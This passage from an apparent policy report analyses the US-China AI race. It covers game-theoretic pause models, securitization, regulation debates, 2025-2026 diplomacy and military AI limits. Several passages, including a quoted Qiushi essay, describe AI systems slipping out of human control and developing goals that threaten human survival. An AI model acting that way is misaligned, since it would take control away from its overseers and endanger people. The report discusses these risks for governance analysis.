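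Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without a formal model, and add that a state that races may lose. They also identify a kind of cooperation that needs no agreement. No state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so whoever learns how to keep such a system safe has a selfish reason to share the method. The United States had a similar reason during the Cold War to tell the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect because a method for controlling AI could also help a rival build more capable systems.

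### Leaders and laggards

The examples so far treat the two states as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows one to be ahead. It assumes that a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and that a state that pauses has no chance of causing one. If both pause, one of them still eventually develops superintelligence, but safely.

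Depending on the numbers, both states pause, both race, they face an assurance game, or the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up. Roussel and colleagues call the last case "Subversion".

Let C be the cost of a catastrophe, measured against a safe victory worth 1. Let W be the winner's advantage, which is 1 if the loser gets nothing and 0 if both do equally well. Let q be a state's chance of coming second when both pause. If both states are fairly sure how much capability superintelligence requires, a state keeps to a mutual pause when C is at least about

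5.18 × W × q − 1

In a winner-takes-all race between equals, q is 0.5 and the threshold is about 1.6, so a pause is in a state's interest even if the harm from a catastrophe would be only a little greater than the benefit of victory. For a state that is certain to come second, the threshold rises to about 4.2, because a pause guarantees its defeat. A state far ahead will pause almost regardless of how bad a catastrophe would be.

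A close race makes it harder for one state to pause first but easier for both to sign an agreement. Roussel and colleagues think mutual racing is most likely when states are nearly level. An article in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the contest is, since both states could then get powerful AI at about the same time and keep the balance of power. These views appear to conflict, but the formulas in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* are consistent with both. Between equals, neither state will pause alone unless a catastrophe would be about 8.9 times as bad as victory would be good, while a joint pause requires a ratio of only 1.6.

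The United States and China may be close enough for this to matter. Lee cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March 2026. But the United States has far more computing power, so Chinese leaders might reasonably expect the gap to grow. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal.

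*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence about how people behave in this position. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race, and falling behind drove unsafe choices. Heads of government have advisers and more time to think than the participants did, but they have more to lose.

Sharing the benefits could also persuade the laggard. Under the formula, if the states agreed to share enough to halve the winner's advantage, a state certain to come second would keep to the pause at a threshold of about 1.6 instead of 4.2. Values-based frameworks recommend such sharing because it is fair, but it would also make a security agreement easier to keep. Peters's claim of complementarity depends on mechanisms of this kind.

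### Can states punish a broken agreement later?

Governments make decisions about AI every year, so a state that breaks an agreement may regret it later. Abraham and colleagues consider a "grim trigger" strategy, in which each country restrains itself until the other accelerates, and then accelerates permanently. This threat can sustain an agreement if AGI is probably a long way off and steady development brings better returns in the meantime than a mutual race.

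But AGI arrives only once, so as it gets closer, fewer chances remain to punish a state that cheats, and the temptation to cheat grows. This is a good argument for reaching agreement early, before either state thinks it could win the race next year.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is less optimistic. In Root's simplest game between the United States and China, both choose to sabotage each other even though cooperation would bring more growth. Repeated play, new "wonder weapons" and the option to strike first each make the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds the accumulating risks of misuse, proliferation and loss of control. The models therefore differ on the value of repeated play, but in each of them a large enough shared danger can change what rivals want.

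### Do leaders see the same danger?

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the risks the same way, but Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, thinks they don't. Chinese policymakers worry more about political unrest, deepfakes of their leaders and harm to children than about human extinction. They also seem to think AI is a long way from rapidly improving itself, partly because Chinese companies have less computing power. Chan asks why they would agree to slow down when they see no crisis coming.

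One state that doubts the danger is enough to start a race. In the report's example, suppose American leaders put the risks at 15% and 18%, while Chinese leaders think a lone racer creates only a 2% risk. Racing alone is worth 4.6 to China, more than it gets from mutual restraint. The Americans expect China to race, so they race too, even though they believe this makes a catastrophe more likely.

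It isn't clear whether the US or Chinese government would be harder to convince that mutual restraint is in its interest. After President Trump and President Xi met in Washington in September 2026, The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development* reported that Xi had stressed both countries' responsibility to keep AI under human control, while Trump wanted to leave AI development largely as it was. Trump had also used a speech to the UN General Assembly to reject calls for international cooperation. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence, and warn that American talk of a race could lead it to start.

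Roussel and colleagues believe that leaders are becoming more worried. They point to open letters from scientists, opinion polls, the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023 and the government safety institutes that followed. These show that the subject has become respectable, but presidents may still be unwilling to give up an advantage because of it. Trump's position in 2026 suggests that concern among experts and voters can rise for years without changing American policy.

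Leaders might still agree on narrower dangers. According to the Indian Express, the most feasible areas for cooperation are notification of serious AI incidents and rapid communication about cyberattacks. Both governments can want a hotline without agreeing about superintelligence. A hotline would reduce the risk of accidental war, though it would not restrain the AI race.

### Could a state tell if its rival cheated?

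In an assurance game, a state that believes its rival is restraining itself has no reason to cheat, so Katzke and Futerman argue that inspections need not be perfect. Some American hawks expect China to sign an agreement and then break it, while American courts hold the United States to its side. This objection would be decisive in a prisoner's dilemma, where each state wants to cheat, but not in an assurance game. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each state gets 10 if both restrain and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and a lone restrainer 0. Restraint is then the better choice if a state sees more than about an 11% chance that its rival will restrain.

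Neither state can be sure which game the other thinks it is playing. Chinese leaders who believed the danger was small would have reason both to cheat and to claim that they were terrified.

Inspections also carry risks, because what inspectors learn can help an attacker. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think this conflict between transparency and security explains why arms control is so rare. Katzke and Futerman expect the problem to be manageable for superintelligence, because its training would need unusually large data centres that states could keep apart from military computers. They acknowledge that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could change that. Martin and Kelly (2026) also maintain in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can verify and audit limits on frontier development.

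Openness can make a race more dangerous, because each side learns how close the other is. In *Racing to the Precipice*'s example of two fully hostile teams, the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when each team knows its own and its rival's capabilities. In a later model, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, however, rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less, while those who discover that they are close cut more corners. Public information is more dangerous than private information in that model only when a small lead usually decides the race. An agreement should therefore probably limit development at the same time as it opens laboratories to inspectors, rather than begin with openness alone.

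### Companies and elections

A state includes companies with interests of their own. The Indian Express describes the same problem at two levels: companies can't slow down because of other companies, and countries can't because of other countries. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for international cooperation at the UN in September 2026, but a company that is alone in delaying a model may lose customers and investors.

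A government can solve the first problem by imposing the same rule on all its companies, but it may not want to. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying behind the idea of a race with China comes from the technology industry, which benefits from weaker regulation. Lee suspects the opposite, that market leaders may call for restraint to protect themselves from newcomers. Both motives are plausible, and a politician hearing from a company cannot easily tell either from honest concern.

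Elections also shorten the period over which leaders weigh consequences. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American president's party may prefer policies that help it win within four years, even if they harm the country later. A president could get credit for a technological lead and leave office before anyone knew whether pursuing it had been safe. A president might therefore have reason to reject restraint even when it would serve the national interest.

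### When a state prefers the gamble

A state may also understand the danger and accept it. *Superintelligence Strategy*, as quoted by Rendall and colleagues, warns that the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" could return, with officials tolerating a double-digit risk of losing control of AI because they think falling behind would be worse.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which building superintelligence despite the danger would be rational for a state that cares only about its own survival. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States stops. American leaders regard Chinese domination as no better than human extinction, so they choose the smaller risk and go ahead.

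The calculation is different for humanity as a whole. If a Chinese project had the same 10% chance of losing control of its AI, American restraint would reduce the overall risk of losing control from 10% to 2%, but would create an 18% chance of Chinese domination. Arthur Compton, a physicist who worked on the atomic bomb, also considered humanity as a whole when he discussed the possibility that the first test would destroy the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". Someone who feared a permanent tyranny might disagree with Compton, but could not treat Chinese domination and loss of control as the same for the billions of people who are neither American nor Chinese.

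People outside the two superpowers make up about four-fifths of the world's population. They would die in the catastrophe too, but neither superpower's payoff includes their losses. National interest and the common good can both favour restraint, but the common good therefore favours it at a much lower level of risk. In the report's example, a selfish state races alone at a 5% risk because its payoff is 4 rather than 3, while the rest of the world bears the same risk and receives neither payoff.

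## Does great-power rivalry weaken shared rules on AI?

A president who weighs the danger of an AI race against the benefits of winning it might still choose restraint. But critics of national-security thinking doubt that governments will make this comparison. They fear that once officials see AI as a contest with an enemy, they will think any rule that slows their country's companies helps the enemy.

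Suppose a legislature is debating a bill that would make companies let outsiders test their most powerful models for three months before release. If legislators treat this as a matter of product safety, they will ask whether the tests would prevent enough harm to justify the delay, as they have long done with medicines and aircraft. Then a general testifies that China will use those three months to catch up. The tests are as useful as before, but anyone who votes for them now has to answer the accusation that they are helping China. Chinese officials can make the same argument about the United States, so both countries may end up without the tests.

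An international rule would remove the disadvantage, because both countries would lose the three months. But to negotiate one, each government has to talk to its enemy, reveal something about what its laboratories can do, and accept limits. If security thinking makes this politically impossible, Peters has the relationship backwards, and the security plan destroys the conditions the planetary common good depends on.

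### How an issue becomes a security matter

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the standard account of this process, which they called securitization, in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). It begins when someone with authority declares that something people value, usually the state, faces a threat to its survival. If the audience accepts this, leaders can take the issue out of ordinary politics, with its hearings and lawsuits, and handle it with secrecy and emergency powers. The theory concerns what people treat as a threat, whether or not the threat is real. Buzan and his colleagues generally preferred to return issues to ordinary politics where possible.

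In a 2009 article, Buzan and Wæver extended securitization theory to claims about threats to much larger groups, up to the whole of humanity. The warning that superintelligence could kill everyone is one such claim. It has the same form as a warning about China and might justify equally drastic measures, but rivals would have a reason to take them together. The effect of securitization on shared rules therefore depends a good deal on what people think the threat is.

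### The Regulation Sacrifice

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, thinks that fear of rival states has mostly outweighed support for shared rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that each month gained by moving faster does more for national security than any risk reduction from oversight. Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that states are competing, but argues that deregulation would make them safer only if three assumptions were true.

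The first is that a lead gained by deregulating will last. Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. The Stanford figure that Lee cites for March 2026, 2.7%, suggests that the gap stayed small. This is good evidence against a lasting lead so far, but it doesn't address whether a small lead could become a large one once AI takes over AI research, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect.

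Supporters of deregulation also assume that rules slow innovation considerably. Abiri replies that well-designed rules often help it, but acknowledges that much of the research concerns environmental regulation. One review Abiri cites found that such regulation generally has small effects on competitiveness. This is stronger evidence that rules do companies little harm than that rules speed them up. The finding also may not apply to AI, because a limit on exhaust fumes is quite different from a rule that delays the release of a finished model by three months.

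The last assumption is that racing without safeguards improves security overall. Abiri expects it to reduce security, soon through more AI-assisted hacking and disinformation, then by helping groups of modest means develop biological weapons, and eventually by producing systems that nobody can control. This is the most persuasive part of the argument because it doesn't depend on what China does. If a carelessly released American model helps a terrorist make a pathogen, Americans are in danger even if the United States is well ahead of China.

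One can believe in the race without accepting the Regulation Sacrifice. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, favors regulation that supports innovation so that the United States keeps its lead. It also warns that other countries would trust American technology less if the government politicized its relationship with the AI companies.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, objects to the idea of an AI race. In 2018 he and Stephen Cave warned that talk of a race was dangerous even if no race existed, because it could discourage cooperation and push developers to cut corners. His 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* argues that there was little evidence that China was racing to build superintelligence in the way American rhetoric described, and that the rhetoric could bring such a race about. Citing this paper, Abiri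 says the idea survives because it suits companies that want less oversight and politicians who want a simple story.

By late 2026 the word "fiction" was harder to defend, at least for companies. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to train itself fully, and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea". This doesn't show that the Chinese state is racing. It could mean that the American warnings were right all along, or that they helped to create what they warned about.

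Race rhetoric doesn't always persuade lawmakers either. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Supporters warned that the country would lose the race to China without it, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

### The refusals of 2025

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a non-binding statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

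The American government did not explain in detail why it rejected the statement, but Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit suggested why. In the passages that Abiri quotes, Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance. The second warning concerns security, but it is a better argument for protecting models from theft than for rejecting a statement with no legal force.

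Britain's complaint was almost the reverse. A spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Taken at face value, this means Britain wanted the shared text to cover security more fully, which is closer to integrating security into shared rules than to rejecting them. A government source denied that Britain was trying to please Washington. Outsiders can't easily test that denial, because Britain was hoping to avoid American tariffs at the time and would have denied it whether or not it was true.

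Three days after the summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and created a team with the interior ministry to study criminal uses of AI. The change looks like a clear case of securitization and narrowed the institute's public purpose, but the institute kept working on the most serious dangers. In July 2025, with partners including Canada's AI safety institute, it launched a £15 million international fund for alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI systems act as their developers intend.

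In June 2025 the United States turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had long used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. His complaint fits poorly with Abiri's account, in which security is the pretext for removing regulation. CAISI kept the tests that defence officials cared about, including those for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Its tasks also included looking for hidden flaws in foreign AI systems, and it gained the job of guarding against burdensome foreign rules on American technology.

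The clearest rejection of shared rules came from Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who told the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The UN launched its Global Dialogue the next day. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the United States was alone in pushing back. It attributes the refusal to beliefs in the administration that international bodies favour burdensome regulation, promote cultural agendas at odds with American values, and are increasingly open to Chinese influence. Kratsios also called concern about existential risk an "ideological fixation".

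The administration wanted other countries to use American products instead. The White House's executive order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (July 2025) aims to have American AI technologies, standards and "governance models" adopted worldwide, partly to "secure our continued technological dominance".

### Did rivalry cause the American retreat?

The timing of recent agreements suggests that great-power rivalry does not always weaken shared rules on AI. According to CSIS, the United States endorsed the OECD's AI Principles in 2019 and helped found an international AI partnership in 2020, both during Trump's first term. Under President Biden, it signed the Bletchley Park summit declaration in 2023 and led a UN General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024. Rivalry with China was already intense. The Biden administration had imposed sweeping controls on exports of advanced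 chips in October 2022, and it kept tightening them while it negotiated the Council of Europe's AI treaty. China and the United States also backed each other's UN resolutions on AI in 2024. The Chinese resolution was about helping poorer countries build AI capacity.

So the same rivalry was compatible with very different policies on shared rules, and much of the change in 2025 probably came from the new administration's general dislike of regulation and international bodies. Officials who think the main danger is imaginary will find the rules too burdensome, whether or not there is a rivalry with China.

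But this comparison can't fully rule out rivalry as a cause. DeepSeek had released R1 three weeks before the Paris summit, so the contest was arguably closer in 2025 than it had been a year earlier. The administration's stated reasons don't settle the question, because a politician who dislikes regulation for other reasons can conveniently cite China to argue against it. To separate the effect of rivalry from that of a dislike of regulation, we would want to see the same administration without a Chinese competitor, or an administration committed to regulation when China was about to overtake the United States, but neither case exists.

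If rivalry alone turned governments against shared rules, we would expect China, which faces the same rivalry, to have rejected them too.

### China's universal language

President Xi announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, one day after the United States tightened its chip controls. The initiative calls for human control of AI and an equal right for all countries to develop it. It also opposes exclusive groups and technological barriers that hold other countries back, an obvious reply to Washington.

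It draws on the idea of a "community with a shared future for humankind", Xi's main foreign-policy slogan, which has been in China's constitution since 2018. The idea sounds much like Peters's planetary common good. The main difference is that its members are mainly states, each free to choose its own path, whereas UNESCO and the Council of Europe give individuals claims against their own governments. A rule against mass surveillance, which fits naturally in a community of people, can therefore look like interference in a community of sovereign states.

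China's foreign ministry calls AI an asset shared by all humanity and wants the UN to play the main role in governing it, according to Rediff's *Why China Is Pushing For International AI Governance* (2026). In 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with a headquarters tentatively planned for Shanghai, and 29 countries signed an agreement in July 2026 to establish it. Tanner and colleagues take this as a sign that China wants to build an alternative structure for AI governance. That fits poorly with the claim that the UN should lead, though a separate organization could still help poorer countries with training and technology.

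On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance") (青原, 2026). Qing Yuan warns that frontier models already show signs of slipping out of human control, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan argues that no country can handle such dangers alone because they cross borders. In Buzan and Wæver's terms, this argument is securitization on behalf of humanity.

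But Qing Yuan also accuses "individual countries" of treating too much of AI as a security matter, repeatedly imposing export controls, and forming small clubs that bypass the UN. Qing Yuan argues that this has damaged trust between the great powers and made it hard to cooperate on military AI and joint risk assessment. Abiri and Ó hÉigeartaigh make essentially the same complaints, but in this essay the complaints serve the interests of the Chinese government, which wants American chips. Qing Yuan also objects that too many overlapping bodies govern AI, yet praises China for adding another.

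It is uncertain how much the essay says about Chinese policy. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, calls it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, but adds that some may read it as the journal's own view and that it doesn't call for slowing down. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records that Xi had already spoken that July of preventing loss of control. The security services seem to have other priorities. Thorbecke's *AI Armageddon looks different from China* describes a September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, that ranks the threat to social stability from deepfakes and influence operations first and cyberthreats second, and doesn't mention extinction.

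Those priorities have shaped Chinese law. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in China have had to uphold "core socialist values" and keep out content that endangers national security or incites people to overthrow the state. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment. China has also used export controls of its own. In October 2025 its commerce ministry announced licensing rules for rare earths that covered uses in advanced chips and in AI with military potential, then suspended them within weeks as part of a trade truce with the United States.

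China's content rules don't fit Abiri's pattern. The Chinese government imposed more regulation on its AI companies because the security threat it had in mind was unrest at home, whereas a government that mainly fears falling behind will want fewer rules. But China's rules protect the Communist Party's control over what people read, so few supporters of a values-based framework would count them as a success.

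### When does universal language serve national advantage?

Carr, who distrusted appeals to universal interests, would have expected this. His suspicion is useful, but it applies to nearly every proposal, because a government rarely proposes a rule that would seriously harm it. A more discriminating test is whether the proposer would accept a rule that goes against some of its own interests.

China gives up little at present by supporting a UN-centred system. The UN's new bodies can't discuss military AI or inspect laboratories, and a norm against "technological barriers" would require sacrifices mainly from the United States. An offer to open Chinese data centres to inspectors, or to accept limits on surveillance exports, would be a stronger sign of commitment.

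The United States does no better. Its export order openly states American dominance as an aim. Washington previously used universal language too, and rules on "trustworthy" AI suited American companies that already had compliance departments. The United States also keeps the power to decide who benefits, because it promotes global openness to American products while restricting the best American chips.

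Self-interest doesn't make a proposal wrong. If a Chinese-backed organization trains engineers in Laos, they still gain the skills, and if American pressure keeps a surveillance system out of Zambia, people there may well be freer. Academic work can also agree with a government without speaking for it. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* is a study led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) for the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-based body, with contributors from Alibaba, Tencent and several foreign universities. It invokes the shared future for humankind, proposes a UN-centred system, and criticizes "some countries" for export controls. The criticism may be correct, but an American official would be more likely to listen if the study had criticized China's controls as sharply.

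### Three ways that values could follow from rivalry

Bill Drexel of the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, takes for granted that universalist language serves national advantage and asks how the United States could use such language better. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (2026), he distinguishes three ways in which competition between the United States and China could decide which values AI carries.

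Drexel thinks the default view in Washington is probably mistaken. That view is "breakaway dominance", in which one country gains so large a lead in AI that its values spread along with its power, as British law and language spread with British industry. If it were right, a government would only have to move fast, but Chinese laboratories tend to trail American ones by only months. Even the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted just four years.

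In the second model, values spread through products. A city that buys a Chinese "smart city" system may also get surveillance tools designed for authoritarian control, and a developer who builds on a cheap Chinese model may inherit its omissions about Chinese politics. Drexel complains that the US government has no vision of the values it wants in AI comparable to the Chinese government's, and that American products sometimes erode democracy. He also thinks the values built into a technology do not always last, as when China turned the internet, which American engineers had designed to resist central control, into a tool for censorship.

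In the third model, "emergent control regimes", rivals build up rules over time because each finds them useful. Drexel's main example is nuclear weapons, which the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting. He expects the power that designs and promotes workable controls to gain an advantage, and thinks the United States, with its many allies, is well placed to be that power. The US declaration on the responsible military use of AI is one of the few attempts at such controls so far.

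Drexel says that the models can operate together, and recommends a presidential council or congressional commission to work out what democratic AI should be for. His account explains how a government concerned only with competition might come to support shared rules, but it also shows how fragile those rules could be. If Washington openly regards a rule as a way to "rout China diplomatically", Beijing has good reason to suspect a trap. Rules are most likely to survive that suspicion when each side can see the benefits for itself, such as keeping AI-designed pathogens away from terrorists.

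### When security concern produces rules

Washington also tightened its AI policy somewhat in 2026, for security reasons, whereas Abiri's argument implies that the policy would have loosened steadily as the contest went on.

In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War national-security law, to make developers of the most powerful AI models report their safety tests to the government. This was one of the few binding federal duties on frontier AI. President Trump, who often spoke of the AI race, revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

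In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking ability, and gave it to selected organizations so they could repair their software. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order doesn't mention Mythos, but nearly all of it concerns cyberattacks, and the timing makes a connection likely.

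The order requires agencies to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models", and developers can then give the government access to those models before other trusted partners get them. The order also sets up a clearinghouse to find and repair software flaws, and directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better defences.

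Parts of this help people outside the United States, since a repair to widely used software protects users in other countries too. But participation is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order doesn't directly mention testing and gives the country's main standards agency only a consultative role. It is also unclear how the scheme relates to CAISI, which signed its own testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May.

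Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to turning such measures into shared rules. Other governments can't adopt a benchmark they aren't allowed to see. The NSA also exploits software flaws to spy, so it has a reason to keep some of them secret rather than have them fixed.

The same mixture appears in the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026. Its name comes from the administration's preferred term for AI. Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. According to the Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026), Trump gave the force 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the federal government's role, so its report is due around 1 February 2027. The force is supposed to consult public interest groups and religious organizations as well as companies, so someone like Peters could in principle be heard. But its first stated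 purpose is to keep the United States ahead, and Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high".

Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* reports that the announcement came days after leading AI companies agreed at the White House to internal controls, external audits and regular discussions of safety standards. These promises are also voluntary. Still, external audits are a standard part of values-based frameworks, and an administration that had dismissed existential risk a year earlier was now asking for them.

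Rivalry has also produced cooperation within one camp. Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025, is a non-binding declaration on securing supplies of chips, AI technology and rare earths. Ten partners, including Germany, the EU and Argentina, joined at its second summit in June 2026, bringing the number of signatories to 24, according to Tanner and colleagues. Taiwan endorsed the principles separately. The State Department is planning a system to confirm the origin of chips and minerals and speed them through customs, starting with a pilot in Panama's ports.

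Pax Silica is the kind of club that Qing Yuan complains about, and it offers little to a country without minerals or factories. But reliable records of where chips come from and go would also help inspectors under a future treaty. That use depends on whether China could trust records that its rival keeps.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. In Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The two governments described the agreement in similar terms, but The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who told the news agency AFP that a hotline's value depends on what counts as an incident and who answers at each end. For example, a stolen model would call for a different conversation from an accidental intrusion by an AI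 agent.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. The Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The two presidents still met in Shenzhen on 19 November as planned.

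After Trump and Xi met, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said this had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview called America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump announced that he and Xi would also set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be or when negotiations would start. jacquesthibs notes that China's record of the meeting is short and adds little.

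This is more cooperation than the securitization argument would suggest. New chip controls did not end the talks, and the US president was promising joint rules with China fourteen months after his administration rejected global governance of AI at the UN in September 2025. The two countries had already reached a similar agreement in Lima in 2024, when Biden and Xi declared that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* cites that declaration as evidence that limited progress is possible.

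But both sides gave up very little by making these commitments. Neither government had said it wanted machines to start major military operations on their own. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that the two governments still have to decide what counts as a major action and how much human involvement is enough. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a target chosen by an AI system is involved in the decision, but only barely. The agreement also doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI.

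Several things could explain Trump's change of tone. Repeated technology outages had led him to replace the White House's cyber director, and voters in both parties had turned against the rapid building of data centres. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that Trump's confidence in America's lead over China gave him more room to approve the talks, according to The Straits Times. If Chan is right, the talks could end once China catches up. He also considers an arms-control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

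The United States and China have agreed to rules that do not change their relative positions, such as a hotline, and have avoided any that would slow one side more than the other. Rivalry therefore seems to have affected which rules they would accept more than whether they would accept any, which is a narrower claim than the critics first made. The rules that rivalry excludes, including limits on the largest training runs and inspections of data centres, would do the most to prevent a dangerous race to superintelligence.

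## Can ethical limits hold inside military and intelligence use?

A state can set ethical limits on its own strategy without its rival's agreement. The main AI treaty and the EU's AI Act exempt military and intelligence work, so these limits have to come from elsewhere, such as presidential orders, supplier contracts, the courts or agreements between armed forces. The United States tried all of these between 2023 and 2026, with mixed results.

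### What limits are worth and what they cost

Some limits make armed forces better at their job. An AI system that picks the wrong targets wastes missiles and makes new enemies. Allies share intelligence more readily with a government they trust to use it lawfully. Commanders need to know who is responsible for an attack, and a president would lose some control over the armed forces if their weapons could attack on their own.

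The main drawback of requiring human approval is delay. Suppose 200 drones approach a base and four officers divide the work of approving shots, taking 15 seconds per drone. They need 12.5 minutes, by which time the drones have arrived. For this reason, navies have for decades let missile defences on warships fire automatically. Clubic's *La Russie bloque à Genève la voie à un traité* reports that Laurent Gisel, a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), accepts that these systems comply with the law of war, partly because they operate far from civilians.

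The argument from speed, though strong for defence against incoming weapons, is weak for planned attacks such as bombing a list of buildings. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*. Spending a full hour checking each of 1,000 targets would take 125 analysts one eight-hour shift, which the Pentagon could easily staff.

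The other worry, that a rival without limits will win, also applies to some limits more than others. The United States could lose a battle because it had banned autonomous drones. A ban on mass surveillance of Americans would barely weaken it in a war over Taiwan, though officers hunting for Chinese spies might object that the ban would make their work harder.

### The 2024 list and its replacement

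In October 2024, President Biden signed NSM-25, a national security memorandum on AI. In it, he urged agencies to adopt AI but also committed the government to protecting human rights and laying the groundwork for stable international governance (official text on govinfo). The White House set out the detailed limits in a companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which banned some uses and required safeguards for others.

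President Trump signed the replacement on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which includes the framework.

| Subject | 2024 framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Agencies may not remove the human from actions critical to informing or executing a president's decision to start or stop using them. | No mention. |
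| Surveillance | No profiling or tracking of people solely because they exercise rights such as free speech. | No "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". |
| Free speech | No unlawful suppression of speech or of the right to a lawyer. | No censorship, and no embedding of ideological bias. |
| Discrimination | No unlawful disadvantage based on race, sex, religion, disability or similar traits. | No specific ban, but use must respect the Constitution and civil liberties. |
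| Inferences about people | No inferring religion or politics from biometric data alone, and no inferring emotions without a lawful and justified reason. | No mention. |
| Civilian casualties | No AI estimates before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff. | No specific rule, but a general duty to test systems. |
| Immigration | AI may not make the final decision on a person's status, including asylum. | No mention. |
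| Intelligence reports | Reports based solely on AI output must carry a warning. | No mention. |
| Autonomous weapons | The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 applies. | The Pentagon must update that directive within 90 days and review it yearly. |
| International commitments | Military AI must follow the 2023 Political Declaration, described below. | No mention. |

The framework also covered "high-impact" uses, such as tracking people with real-time facial recognition for military action, or labelling someone a suspected terrorist. Before such a use, an agency had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions, check it for harmful bias and train its operators. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system. NSPM-11 has no such list. It orders agencies to write a new governance policy within 90 days, along with a classified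 annex.

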